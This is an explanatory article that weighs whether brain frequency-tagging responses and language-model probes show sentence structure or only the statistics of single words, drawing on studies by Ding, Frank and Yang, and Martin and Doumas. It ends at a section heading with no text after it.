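# Syntax or word statistics: testing whether brain and language-model signals encode sentence structure

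## How word statistics can look like syntax

Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. Listeners can't hear this grouping directly, so they have to work out which words belong together. Neuroscientists, psycholinguists and researchers who study language models (programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text) have offered brain responses, reading times and the models' internal states as evidence of this grouping. But words in the same phrase also tend to follow regular patterns of type, meaning and frequency, and a system that registered only those patterns could produce much the same measurements.

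### The phrase tree

Much of the dispute turns on four-word sentences such as "dry fur rubs skin", which Nai Ding and colleagues played to listeners in their 2016 brain-recording experiments. The sentence has this structure:

```
               S
         ______|______
        |             |
        NP            VP
      __|__         __|__
     |     |       |     |
    Adj    N       V     N
     |     |       |     |
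    dry   fur    rubs   skin
```

The labels directly above the words mark their parts of speech: adjective (Adj), noun (N) and verb (V). The labels higher up mark a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and the whole sentence (S). A constituent is a word or group of words that acts as a unit in the grammar. In the drawing, all the words connected below a single label form a constituent. A rough test is whether a pronoun can replace the words. The pronoun "it" can replace "dry fur", but no pronoun can replace "fur rubs".

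Hierarchical structure is the nesting of words in phrases, and of phrases in larger phrases and sentences. The same words in the same order can have different structures. Slaats and Martin (2025) give the example "old men and women" in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, where "old" describes either the men alone or both groups.

### Six regularities that go along with phrases

Ding, Melloni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Rule-based and word-level statistics-based processing of language* that people seldom hear ungrammatical sentences, so grammatical rules affect which words tend to follow which. These statistical patterns make it harder to find evidence of grammar itself.

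The simplest of these traces is the repetition of word categories. In the stream "dry fur rubs skin fat rat sensed fear", every second word is a noun and every fourth word is a verb. Each phrase is two words long and each sentence is four, so nouns recur at the phrase rate and verbs at the sentence rate.

Word vectors capture finer distinctions than parts of speech do. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from text so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. Frank and Yang (2018), in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, used such vectors to argue that properties of single words can account for the brain responses. The vectors for "fur" and "skin" are alike, the vector for the animate noun "rat" is somewhat different, and the vector for "rubs" is more different still. When each word in the stream is replaced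 by its vector, similar numbers recur at the phrase rate, even though no step has combined any two words.

The brain also responds less to a word when it is related in meaning to the words before it, and words within a sentence are usually closer in meaning than words on either side of a sentence boundary. Jin, Lu and Ding (2020) observe in *Low-frequency neural activity reflects rule-based chunking during speech listening* that this alone would make the response larger at the start of each sentence. In the stream above, "skin" is related to "fur" and "rubs", whereas "fat" starts a new topic.

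Transitional probability is the probability of the next word or syllable given the current one. It is estimated by dividing the number of times a pair occurs by the number of pairs that begin with the same item. For the words "pretty baby", *Word Segmentation Cues in German Child-Directed Speech* cites 0.8 for the step from "pre" to "ty" and 0.0003 for the step from "ty" to "ba", so a sharp drop marks the word boundary. Zhao, Martin and Coopmans (2024), in *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking*, describe the same pattern for words within phrases. The steps inside "dry fur" and "rubs skin" are more probable than the step from "fur" to "rubs", so the probabilities rise and fall in time with the phrases.

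Word frequency is another cue. *Finding phrases* explains that small grammatical words are extremely common and, in English, typically begin phrases. For speech to children, *Exploring the “anchor word” effect in infants* cites a corpus of about 2.6 million words in which "the" occurs 81,029 times and "play" 4,096 times. A very common word begins each noun phrase in "the dog chased the cat", while "dry fur rubs skin" contains no such words.

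Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given what came before it. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the context is just the preceding word, surprisal is transitional probability on a logarithmic scale. With longer contexts, it also reflects many other things, including syntax.

Slaats and Martin trained two small neural networks on a toy grammar of 27 words, one on intact sentences and the other on the same sentences with the words scrambled. On new grammatical sentences, average surprisal was 1.86 bits for the first network and 2.88 bits for the second, so structure in the training text lowered surprisal. Yet the two sets of values correlated at 0.92, which Slaats and Martin attributed to word frequency, since it was the same in both training sets. A surprisal value therefore reflects both structure and frequency, and one cannot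 tell from the value alone how much each contributes. Nor does surprisal reliably indicate whether a sentence is grammatical. In a Dutch example, "men" in the ungrammatical "a men was lying in the street" had a surprisal of 14.9 bits, lower than the 15.4 bits for "goldfish" in the grammatical "a goldfish was lying in the street".

A statistical account can still include sentence structure, because one can compute probabilities over phrases as well as words. Ding and colleagues argue that the real disagreement is about which units the brain uses to compute them. Statistics over short strings of words can miss the link between pairs such as "either … or", because any number of words can separate them.

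### Frequency tagging

The best-known brain evidence comes from frequency tagging, in which an experimenter presents units at fixed rates and looks for a brain response at exactly those rates. In outline:

1. A speech synthesiser produces each one-syllable word separately, and the experimenter fits every word to 250 milliseconds and joins them without pauses. Words arrive at 4 Hz, or four per second.
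2. Every two words form a phrase and every two phrases form a sentence, so phrases arrive at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz. The sound has a rhythm only at 4 Hz, because no pause or intonation marks the larger units.
3. Participants listen to many such streams while electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, EEG) or magnetic sensors around the head (magnetoencephalography, MEG) record their brain activity.
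4. A Fourier transform splits each recording into regular oscillations, and the researcher checks whether the response at 1, 2 and 4 Hz stands out.

The output of the last step is a power spectrum, a graph of the strength of the signal at each frequency. Two measures help to pick out the part of the signal that keeps time with the speech. Ding, Melloni and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Neural Entrainment to Hierarchical Linguistic Units using Electroencephalography (EEG)*, give formulas for both. For each trial *k* out of *K* trials, the Fourier transform yields a number Xₖ(f), which combines the strength of the oscillation at frequency *f* with its phase θₖ, the point in its cycle at which it starts. Evoked power is

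E(f) = |Σ Xₖ(f)|² / K

Activity out of step with the speech has a different phase on each trial and largely cancels in the sum. Inter-trial phase coherence (ITPC) leaves strength aside and measures only how consistently the phase repeats:

R(f) = [(Σ cos θₖ)² + (Σ sin θₖ)²] / K

With 30 trials, R is 30 if the phase is the same every time, and about 1 on average if the phases are random.

Brain activity is stronger at low frequencies whatever the stimulus, so high evoked power at 1 Hz is weak evidence by itself of a response to the stimulus. Ding and colleagues therefore compared the power at each target frequency with the power at the seven nearest frequency steps on each side. A phrase-rate or sentence-rate response is a peak at that rate that passes such a test.

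Such a peak shows that something recurs at a certain rate, but not what it is. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, compare it with experiments in which people watch a stream of pictures and every *n*th picture shows a face. A peak appears at the face rate, although producing it doesn't require combining pictures into a larger unit. Part of a phrase-rate peak can also be a by-product of the sentence-rate response, because a response that repeats once a second adds power at 2, 3 and 4 Hz unless it is a perfect sine wave. Frank and Yang give this explanation for small peaks at 3 Hz, a rate at which no linguistic unit occurs.

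### Probes and regression baselines

Studies of language models usually use a probe instead of a rhythm. A probe is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from another model's internal states. If it succeeds on examples outside its training data, the states contain information about that property.

Researchers usually analyze reading times and brain responses to natural speech with regression. They first fit a regression baseline, a statistical model that predicts the measurement from word-level properties such as frequency and surprisal. They then add a measure of syntactic structure and check whether the predictions improve.

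*Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe predicts a linguistic property from internal states, while brain regression does the reverse and predicts the signal from the property. But probes can also have baselines. The method in *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a representation adds to what a probe could already extract from a simpler one, such as word vectors alone.

### When a result counts in favour of syntax

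On the structural account, a signal reflects the building or holding of phrases and sentences. On the lexical account, it reflects properties of single words that recur at regular positions. A result favours the structural account only so far as it is more probable under that account than under the lexical one:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | structural) / P(result | lexical)

Suppose that the odds start at 1:1. With invented probabilities, two results might compare as follows:

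- Peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz for "dry fur rubs skin": 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay at 1:1.
- A phrase-rate peak for phrases without category repetition: 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the odds move to 4:1.

The first line roughly matches the impasse that Ten Oever and colleagues describe. Models that build hierarchical structure and models that only process sequences of words can both generate the three peaks, so the peaks alone cannot show which account is right. An argument that one account is simpler can change the prior odds, but not the likelihood ratio.

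The ratio also compares only two accounts at a time. A third, the chunking account, holds that the signal reflects any mental grouping of words, whether or not the grouping rule is grammatical. A result that is strong evidence against the lexical account may be just as probable under chunking as under syntax. A missing peak is also weak evidence if the experiment was too noisy to detect one, because every account then makes that result fairly probable.

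### Four kinds of test

Experimenters therefore look for situations where the accounts predict different results. One approach is to remove the structure but keep the word regularity. Frank and Yang proposed a "word salad" that keeps the adjectives and verbs of the English sentences in place but replaces the nouns with random words from other categories. The structural account predicts no peak at 1 Hz because no consistent sentence structure remains, while the lexical account predicts one because the verbs still occur once a second. Burroughs, Kazanina and Houghton (2021), in *Grammatical category and the neural processing of phrases*, built a comparable stream from adjectives and verbs that form no phrases, such as "rough give ill tell".

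Researchers can also keep the structure and remove the regularity. Burroughs and colleagues strung together phrases of mixed types, such as "that word" and "send less". A phrase ends at every second word, but no part of speech recurs at regular intervals, so only the structural account predicts a phrase-rate peak. Zhao and colleagues varied both factors in a single Mandarin experiment, using streams that had phrases, regular categories, both or neither. They separated structure from sequence only "as much as possible", because the two are highly correlated in natural language.

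Another option is to keep the words the same and change the structure. Jin and colleagues cite "sent her kids story books", which can mean that her kids received story books or that she received story books for kids. Both readings have the same words in the same order, so the word vectors and transitional probabilities are also the same. If the recordings are identical in sound too, a difference in the brain response suggests that it reflects how the listener groups the words. However, the experimenter has to get the listener to adopt one reading, and an instruction to group words in a certain way could produce a response unrelated to grammar.

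Everyday speech and text do not permit this degree of control, so researchers subtract a word-level baseline, by regression or with a conditional probe. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because surprisal contains some syntax, as the toy grammar illustrated. Including surprisal may remove part of the syntactic effect, while omitting it may lead researchers to attribute effects of predictability alone to syntax. Slaats and Martin argue that syntactic predictors are also at a disadvantage because they depend on a theory of grammar and a theory of how the brain parses, either of which may be wrong, whereas surprisal follows from counting words. For these reasons, a null result after subtraction is fairly weak evidence against structure. The strength of a positive result depends on whether the baseline included the word-level properties that mattered.

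### Carrying information and using it

A system can carry information about syntax without using it. A competent reader can recover the phrase structure of sentences on a printed page, but the page does nothing with that structure. Word vectors contain syntactic information indirectly, as Ten Oever and colleagues point out, because the program that produces them learns from neighbouring words. A probe might well recover parts of speech from these vectors even though the program never built a phrase.

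The same caution applies to larger language models. Probing measures whether information is available in a model's internal states, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes from causal use. Some of that information may be left over from earlier processing, and later steps may never use it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that complex probes may infer features that the network does not use. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to alter it inside the model and see whether the output changes accordingly.

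Brain responses raise the same question. A sentence-rate peak shows that some brain activity repeats at the rate of sentences, but comprehension may not depend on that activity. This is harder to test in a listener's brain than in a language model, because experimenters have far fewer ways to intervene.

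## The view that the brain responses reflect phrase structure

In their 2016 study, *Cortical tracking of hierarchical linguistic structures in connected speech*, Nai Ding and colleagues varied how much grammatical structure the speech contained, since they could not switch off listeners' knowledge of grammar. They argued that listeners use grammar to group words into phrases and sentences, and that slow brain activity follows these groups. If so, the peaks in the spectrum of that activity should change whenever the grouping changes, even if the syllable rate stays the same.

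### What the 2016 experiments found

Ding and colleagues recorded MEG while people listened to streams of English or Mandarin Chinese. Each Chinese syllable lasted 250 milliseconds. Each English word lasted 320 milliseconds, which put the English word, phrase and sentence rates at about 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8 Hz.

| What people heard | Peaks in the brain response |
|---|---|
| English sentences such as "dry fur rubs skin" | Word, phrase and sentence rates |
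| Chinese sentences with a two-syllable noun and a two-syllable verb or verb phrase ("old cattle plough the field") | 4, 2 and 1 Hz |
| Only the verbs and verb phrases from those sentences | 4 and 2 Hz |
| Chinese sentences with a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable noun or noun phrase ("braise soup dumplings") | 4 and 1 Hz |
| Shuffled Chinese syllables | 4 Hz |
| Chinese sentences, played to people who knew no Chinese | 4 Hz |

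For the first five conditions, Frank and Yang show averages over eight listeners each.

The verb phrases produced a 2 Hz peak without a 1 Hz peak, so a phrase-rate peak need not be a by-product of the sentence-rate response. The sentences that divide into one syllable plus three have no unit that recurs every two syllables, and they produced a 1 Hz peak but no significant 2 Hz peak.

Listeners who knew no Chinese heard the same sounds as the Chinese speakers, so acoustics cannot explain why only the Chinese speakers showed the slower peaks. Zhao and colleagues hold that the phrase and sentence rates exist in such a stream only because of what listeners know about grammar.

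The Chinese 2 Hz peak is harder to interpret than the English one. A two-syllable unit in Chinese is often a single word, so a 2 Hz response may come from recognising words rather than combining them. In the English stream, every word has one syllable, so a two-syllable unit has to be a phrase.

Ding and colleagues also used electrodes on the surface of the brain in surgical patients to measure high-gamma activity, fast fluctuations closely linked to how often nearby neurons fire. High-gamma activity followed sentences in the middle and back of the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex along the top of the temporal lobe, and in the left inferior frontal gyrus. It followed phrases in the back of the superior temporal gyrus on both sides. Supporters of the structural account take this as a sign that phrases and sentences engage partly different tissue, which a single rhythm spreading through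 the brain would not explain.

### Replication and the role of understanding

In 2017, Ding and colleagues repeated the English experiment with EEG on 16 students. Each trial contained 12 sentences in a row. In 8 of the 30 trials, three random words replaced part of a sentence. After each trial, the students had to report whether it contained such a fault. For comparison, they also heard an unintelligible version, made by cutting each syllable into five slices and swapping slices between sentences.

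The intelligible sentences produced peaks at the syllable, phrase and sentence rates, while the sliced version produced only the syllable-rate peak. By the power measure, the syllable-rate peak appeared in all 16 students, the sentence-rate peak in 10 and the phrase-rate peak in 7. Students with a stronger sentence-rate response were also better at detecting the random words, but the responses at the other two rates showed no such relation to performance. This correlation links the sentence-rate response to something listeners do with the speech, though attention could increase both the response and detection performance.

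Slicing the syllables destroys both the words and the phrases. The control therefore shows that the slower peaks don't come from the loudness pattern of the sound, but it doesn't show whether the words or the phrases produced them.

The same limit applies to *Prior exposure to speech rapidly modulates cortical processing of high-level linguistic structure* (Meng, Li Hegner and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used noise vocoding, which keeps the slow changes in loudness but blurs the detail that identifies speech sounds. Twenty-three listeners heard vocoded sentences just after clear ones. Their phrase-rate and sentence-rate responses to the vocoded speech were stronger when the clear sentences were the same than when they were different, mainly in the left hemisphere. The word-rate response did not change significantly. A separate group of 30 people could report a larger share of the vocoded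 words after hearing the matching clear version. So the phrase-rate and sentence-rate responses depend on intelligibility, as the structural account requires. But listeners who have just heard the clear version can recognise the words as well as the phrases.

### The control for transitional probability

To find out whether the brain needs drops in transitional probability to locate boundaries, Ding and colleagues included an artificial language in the 2016 study. A "sentence" had three positions, each with its own set of three syllables, and a computer drew one syllable from each set at random. Whatever the current syllable, each possible next syllable had a probability of 1/3:

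P(next syllable | current syllable) = 1/3

This holds both within a sentence and from the last syllable of one sentence to the first of the next, so the probabilities can't be used to tell where sentences begin. Syllables arrived at about 3.3 Hz (one every 0.3 seconds) and sentences at about 1.1 Hz.

Five people heard 33 of these sentences in a row, and their brain responses peaked only at the syllable rate. The experimenters then explained the rule, had the listeners memorise which syllables belonged to which position, and played versions with a short gap after each sentence. When the listeners heard the gapless stream again, their responses had a new peak at the sentence rate.

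Even with so few listeners, this is good evidence that a peak can arise without any dip in transitional probability, but it is weaker evidence for grammar. The sentences have three positions in a row and no phrases inside them, so the result involves grouping but no hierarchy. The training also gave each syllable a label, its position in the sentence. Each label then recurred at exactly the sentence rate, so a response to the learned labels could also produce the new peak.

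In their review of rule-based and statistical processing, Ding and colleagues build a general argument around this experiment. They argue against the N-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. They point to Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", in which each word is extremely improbable given the one before it. Listeners still process such sentences differently from random lists of words. In noise, for instance, they recognise grammatical but odd sentences more easily than ungrammatical ones. Ding and colleagues explain this by proposing that "green" leads a listener to expect a noun, even if "ideas" is an unlikely one.

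Ding and colleagues' other main example is a 2011 experiment on musical beat by Sylvie Nozaradan and colleagues, in which listeners heard identical, evenly spaced tones. When the listeners imagined a beat on every second or third tone, EEG showed a response at the imagined rate. The tones contained no statistical cue to the metre, so the grouping must have come from the listeners. Ding and colleagues conclude that statistics over neighbouring words are not enough to explain the brain's responses to language, and in many cases are unnecessary.

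The argument is strong against N-gram models. But it was already online in August 2016, so it does not cover the word-vector simulation that Frank and Yang published in 2018, which uses no transitional probabilities. Part of the argument even supports a lexical account. If "green" makes people expect a noun, then listeners are tracking parts of speech, which recur regularly in the English stream. The imagined beat raises another difficulty, because it shows that a listener can produce such a peak by grouping sounds that have no syntax.

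### How phrase building could produce the peaks

An account of the peaks also needs a mechanism that turns a phrase tree into a rhythm. Martin and Doumas (2017), in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, took one from an existing model of analogical reasoning called DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy). DORA is a network with separate layers of units for features, words, phrases and sentences. Its central idea is time-based binding: the network marks which items belong together by when their units fire. For "fun games waste time", the process runs roughly as follows:

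1. The unit for "fun" fires, then the unit for "games". Because they take turns, the two words remain distinct.
2. A phrase unit connected to both stays active while either of them fires, which takes half a second at four words per second.
3. Each unit has a partner that adds up input over time and switches it off at a threshold. When the first phrase unit goes silent, the unit for "waste time" can take over.
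4. A sentence unit stays active through all four words, for one second.

Word units therefore switch on four times a second, phrase units twice and sentence units once. Martin and Doumas ran the English sentences from the 2016 study through the model and found peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz. Streams of phrases gave peaks at 2 and 4 Hz, and word lists gave a peak only at 4 Hz, as in the human recordings.

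They added a condition with no counterpart in the 2016 data, which they called Jabberwocky. The name usually refers to sentences with pseudowords in place of content words, but here it refers to grammatical sentences whose words do not combine into an ordinary meaning. The model again produced all three peaks, although these sentences activated fewer of the units stored in its memory, an average of about 32 against 71 for the normal sentences. The model therefore predicts that the rhythm depends on syntactic structure and persists even without a coherent meaning.

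The simulation shows that a system with phrases can generate the observed pattern. It is much weaker evidence about how a listener finds the phrases, because Martin and Doumas stored the sentence structures in DORA beforehand and then activated them word by word. Word lists had no stored structure, so only word units could fire. Martin and Doumas say that DORA is not a model of parsing, or working out a sentence's structure from its words.

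Martin and Doumas also trained a simple recurrent neural network, which processes words in order and has no built-in phrases, on the same materials. It learned to predict the next word perfectly. For the normal sentences, 5 of its 50 hidden units were consistently active at 4 Hz and none at 1 or 2 Hz. They take this to mean that processing words one after another is not enough to produce the slower rhythms. That seems right for this network, but its input for each word was a random string of ones and zeros. The inputs for two nouns were no more alike than those for a noun and a verb, so the comparison could not test whether similarities between words would produce a rhythm.

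Ding (2020), in *A Structure-based Memory Maintenance Model for Neural Tracking of Linguistic Structures*, starts from memory instead of firing order. To join "fun" to "games", a listener must still have "fun" available when "games" arrives. Ding proposes that the brain holds each word or phrase in a small processing buffer until it becomes part of something larger, then moves it to a longer-term store. MEG would pick up the total load on the buffer. In the simplest version, in which listeners wait for all the parts before building a phrase, the contents after each word are:

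| After hearing | Items in the buffer | Count |
|---|---|---|
| fun | "fun" | 1 |
| games | "fun games" | 1 |
| waste | "fun games", "waste" | 2 |
| time | the whole sentence | 1 |

Suppose that each count lasts for the length of a word and that a finished sentence leaves the buffer when the next one begins. The load then rises for a quarter of a second once every second. The power of such a pulse at *n* Hz is proportional to

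sin²(nπ/4) / n²

which makes the power at 2 Hz half of that at 1 Hz, the power at 3 Hz a ninth, and the power at 4 Hz zero. The 4 Hz peak would have to come from hearing the syllables themselves. Ding's own simulation, which follows the activity of each unit in more detail, likewise gives a response at 1 Hz and its harmonics and treats the sound as a further source at 4 Hz.

On this simplified count, the 2 Hz peak is only a side effect of the sentence cycle, which makes it hard to explain why a stream of unconnected verb phrases, with no sentence cycle, also produced a 2 Hz peak. The buffer rule doesn't specify what should happen in that case, because a phrase leaves the buffer by joining something larger, and these phrases never do. Ding simulated only full four-word sentences and left open how the brain clears items when space runs short.

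Ding also describes a predictive version, in which listeners already expect a noun when they hear "fun", and "waste" partly activates "time" before it arrives. This version produces the same set of peaks, so the spectrum cannot show whether listeners build phrases as the words come in or anticipate them. The spectrum also cannot distinguish Ding's proposal, which attributes the signal to memory load, from DORA, which attributes it to the firing that binds words together. Timing might distinguish the two, but precise predictions are hard to get. *Neural dynamics differentially encode phrases and sentences during spoken language comprehension* (2022), a later test of time-based binding, explains that the model cannot specify the frequency or location of an effect without knowledge of how brain regions are connected.

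Researchers dispute whether slow oscillations are the right signal to study. Kazanina and Tavano argued in a 2022 perspective article that neural oscillations cannot provide a correlate of building syntactic structure. Ding (2022), in *The Neural Correlates of Linguistic Structure Building*, replied that they had seriously misread the 2016 study's arguments and reached contradictory conclusions in different parts of their article.

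### Recordings from inside the brain

Lu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed map of the responses so far in *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*. They recorded from 1,743 contacts on depth electrodes implanted in 20 Mandarin speakers for epilepsy treatment. The patients listened to shuffled syllables, two-syllable phrases and four-syllable sentences, with 40 ten-second trials of each. The table gives the share of contacts whose phase coherence passed a strict threshold at each rate.

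| Stream | 1 Hz | 2 Hz | 4 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables | 0.69% | 0.86% | 28.80% |
| Phrases | 0.17% | 8.20% | 26.68% |
| Sentences | 7.17% | 9.87% | 30.64% |

The slower responses appear almost only when the speech contains the corresponding phrases or sentences, which repeats the 2016 pattern with far better spatial detail. Depth electrodes can also reach Heschl's gyrus, the primary auditory cortex, which the earlier surface electrodes could not. In the left Heschl's gyrus, 96% of contacts followed the shuffled syllables at 4 Hz. In the left superior temporal gyrus, 44% of contacts followed phrases at 2 Hz. In the inferior frontal gyrus, 18% of contacts on the left and 39% on the right also followed sentences, though there were only 23 contacts on the right. Some contacts followed phrases or sentences without following syllables, so their slow response is unlikely to be a distorted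 copy of the response to sound.

High-gamma activity followed speech at far fewer contacts (166 for syllables, 10 for phrases and 18 for sentences). The patients had no task, so Lu and colleagues could not check how closely the patients were attending.

The controls matter more than the number of contacts for deciding whether the responses reflect phrase structure or word properties. The only control below the phrase level was the shuffled syllables, and shuffling breaks up words as well as phrases. Some of the "phrases" are single words, such as *yóukè* ("tourist") and *yīngxióng* ("hero"), so part of the 2 Hz response may reflect word recognition.

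The phrase stream keeps whole words and removes the sentences, which makes it seem a better control for the 1 Hz response, but it also removes the alternation between noun phrases and verb phrases. Each trial contained only one of the two types, whereas in the sentence stream they alternate, with one full cycle per second. Lu and colleagues had no condition that kept this rhythm of word types while removing the structure, and they do not cite Frank and Yang's simulation.

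### The repeated order of parts of speech

The original conditions have the same gap. Of the 60 English sentences, 53 had the order adjective, noun, verb, noun, and the other seven differed only in starting with a numeral or a possessive. The EEG replication used the same materials, and Meng and colleagues built all 180 of their sentences on nearly the same template, so word categories repeat in all of these streams.

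The Chinese conditions changed the word pattern along with the grouping. Removing the nouns eliminated the 1 Hz alternation between nouns and verbs and left a verb or verb phrase every half second. In the sentences made of one syllable followed by a group of three, a verb came once a second and no type of word recurred at 2 Hz. Shuffling the syllables destroyed most of the words, although each syllable kept its original position in the sentence. The listeners who knew no Chinese lacked its vocabulary as well as its grammar.

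## The view that properties of single words are enough

Frank and Yang tested whether the repeated order of word types could produce the peaks by itself. They wrote a simulation that represents words but not phrases or sentences, gave it the word sequences from the 2016 study, and computed power spectra from its output as that study had from MEG data. The simulated spectra closely resembled the human ones.

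### How the simulation works

The word vectors come from Skipgram, a small neural network that takes in one word at a time and learns to predict the five words before it and the five after it. The network has about 300 hidden units between its input and output. After training, a word's vector is the set of connection strengths from that word's input unit to the hidden units.

Frank and Yang trained the network on 644.5 million words of English web text and about 210.8 million words from the Chinese Wikipedia. They first converted the Chinese text to pinyin, which spells out Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters. They did this because the participants heard syllables, and one syllable can match many written characters. They trained the network twelve times per language to represent twelve participants. Vector length varied between runs, with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 25.

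Each vector then has to become a signal that unfolds over time. If *vᵢ* is the number in dimension *i* of the current word's vector, the signal in that dimension *t* milliseconds after the word begins is

wᵢ(t) = εᵢ(t) while t < τ

wᵢ(t) = vᵢ + εᵢ(t) once t ≥ τ

Here εᵢ(t) is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The delay τ represents the time it takes to recognise a word. The simulation draws a new delay for every word from a uniform distribution between 15 and 65 milliseconds. Each word lasts 250 milliseconds, and when the next one starts, the signal drops back to noise until the new vector arrives.

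For "dry fur rubs skin", the output is about 300 parallel signals that change level four times a second. Frank and Yang took a Fourier transform of each signal and averaged the power over all the signals. They counted a frequency as a peak if its power was significantly higher than the average power at the two nearest frequency steps on each side.

In this process, no word affects another. The vector for "fat" is the same before "rat" as anywhere else, even though "fat" can also be a noun.

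### Chinese words of more than one syllable

Many words in the Chinese streams have two or three syllables, so the simulation needs a vector for an unfinished word. Frank and Yang adapted an idea from the Cohort model, a theory of spoken word recognition in which the first sounds of a word activate every word that begins with them. For *lǎoniú gēngdì* ("old cattle plough the field"), it works like this:

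1. After *lǎo*, the vector is the average of the vectors for all words that begin with *lǎo*, with common words counting for more.
2. After *niú*, only words that begin with *lǎoniú* remain in the average.
3. If no word begins with *lǎoniúgēng*, the set is empty, and *gēng* starts a new one.

The vocabulary alone therefore determines where a new set starts, with no word boundaries marked. A variant that gave the last syllable of each word only that word's vector produced the same pattern of results.

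### Results in the five conditions

| Stream | Peaks in the simulation | Comparison with the human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences | 1, 2 and 4 Hz, small one at 3 Hz | Same pattern, including the small 3 Hz peak |
| Chinese two-syllable noun plus two-syllable verb or verb phrase | 1, 2 and 4 Hz, small one at 3 Hz | Same pattern, but the 3 Hz peak was not significant in people |
| Only the verbs and verb phrases | 2 and 4 Hz | Same pattern |
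| Chinese one-syllable verb plus three-syllable noun or noun phrase | 1 and 4 Hz, small one at 2 Hz | Same pattern, but the 2 Hz peak was not significant in people |
| Shuffled Chinese syllables | 4 Hz, very small one at 1 Hz | No 1 Hz peak in people |

The clearest mismatch is that the simulation produced a 1 Hz peak for shuffled syllables and people did not. Frank and Yang attribute the peak to the shuffling, which kept each syllable's position, so first syllables still differed slightly from third syllables on average. They suggest that listeners stop anticipating words when a sequence contains hardly any, whereas the simulation keeps activating every candidate word.

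The peak was also far smaller than the one for intact sentences. Its statistical significance means little because the simulated participants differed from one another much less than real people do, which made even tiny effects statistically significant.

### Why fixed word properties produce peaks

A short derivation shows where the slow peaks come from. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the average values of one dimension of the vectors at each of the four word positions, taken over all sentences.

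A Fourier transform multiplies the signal by a rotating weight and adds up the results. At 1 Hz, one rotation takes four words, so the weights at the four positions are 1, −i, −1 and i, where i is the square root of −1. The sum for an average sentence is

p₀ − ip₁ − p₂ + ip₃ = (p₀ − p₂) − i(p₁ − p₃)

Power is the squared size of this number:

power at 1 Hz ∝ (p₀ − p₂)² + (p₁ − p₃)²

At 2 Hz, one rotation takes two words, the weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and

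power at 2 Hz ∝ (p₀ − p₁ + p₂ − p₃)²

The 1 Hz expression compares each word position with the position two words later, and the 2 Hz expression compares the odd-numbered positions with the even-numbered ones. Both use only the average for each position, because these averages repeat in every sentence. Over *n* sentences, the power from this repeating part grows with *n*². Individual words also differ from the average for their position, but these differences do not repeat from sentence to sentence. Their power grows only with *n* and spreads over all frequencies, so a peak stands out more clearly in a longer stream.

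Suppose that one dimension is 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else, and that another is 1 for verbs and 0 for everything else. In sentences with the order adjective, noun, verb, noun, the formulas give:

| Dimension | Average at each position | 1 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0, 1, 0, 1 | (0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0 | (0 − 1 + 0 − 1)² = 4 |
| Verb | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 1 | (0 − 0 + 1 − 0)² = 1 |
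| Any dimension with equal averages | *p*, *p*, *p*, *p* | 0 | 0 |

The nouns produce a peak at the phrase rate but not at the sentence rate, while the verbs produce both peaks. Both peaks vanish if each type of word is equally common at every position, however much individual words differ. To rule out the lexical account, an experimenter therefore has to equalize average word properties across positions while leaving the phrases intact.

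The same formulas explain most of the Chinese results. In the stream of verbs and verb phrases, the third and fourth syllables are of the same kind as the first and second, so p₀ = p₂ and p₁ = p₃. This makes the 1 Hz power zero and the 2 Hz power proportional to (p₀ − p₁)². At least part of the difference between p₀ and p₁ must come from word recognition, because the vector averages over many words after one syllable and far fewer after two.

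The sentences with a one-syllable verb are a more demanding test because the formula doesn't guarantee a small 2 Hz peak for them. A dimension with the averages 1, 0, 0, 0 would give the same value in both expressions. The small 2 Hz peak in the simulation depended on the actual vectors, so the simulation could have failed this test.

The weights at 3 Hz are those at 1 Hz with the rotation reversed, and they give the same expression. The 3 Hz peak is smaller because each word's value lasts most of a quarter of a second, and a pulse that long contributes less at higher frequencies. With a 40-millisecond delay, the 3 Hz peak should have about a quarter the power of the 1 Hz peak.

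The simulated 4 Hz peak comes instead from the short stretch of pure noise at the start of each word, because a value that stayed constant for the whole 250 milliseconds would add nothing at that frequency. For this reason, and because people would respond at 4 Hz to the sound alone, the match at that rate doesn't help settle the dispute.

### Parts of speech without meaning

Word vectors mix grammatical and semantic information. For example, "fur" and "skin" are both nouns, and both name body coverings. To separate the two kinds of information, Frank and Yang ran a version in which each English word was represented only by its most frequent part of speech in the web text. They gave each of the 13 resulting categories a vector at right angles to all the others, so that no two categories were more similar than any other two. The spectrum again had peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz.

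The simulation gave each word the label it had most often in the text, regardless of context. For example, "fear" is a noun in "fat rat sensed fear" but can be a verb in other sentences. Some labels must therefore have been wrong for the sentence they were used in. The peaks still appeared because the positions only have to differ on average.

This result shows that repeated categories are enough to produce such spectra, and that the lexical account does not depend on the details of Skipgram. Frank and Yang point out that it is not evidence that the brain stores parts of speech, because the original vectors produced similar spectra even though they grouped words by category only approximately.

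It also means that some evidence that seems to favour structure is neutral. Martin and Doumas predicted that the slow peaks would persist in grammatical sentences without a coherent meaning. The category-only version predicts the same for any such sentences that keep the usual order of parts of speech. Both accounts therefore predict slow peaks for a stream of four-word sentences like "colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

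### Two further findings from the 2016 study

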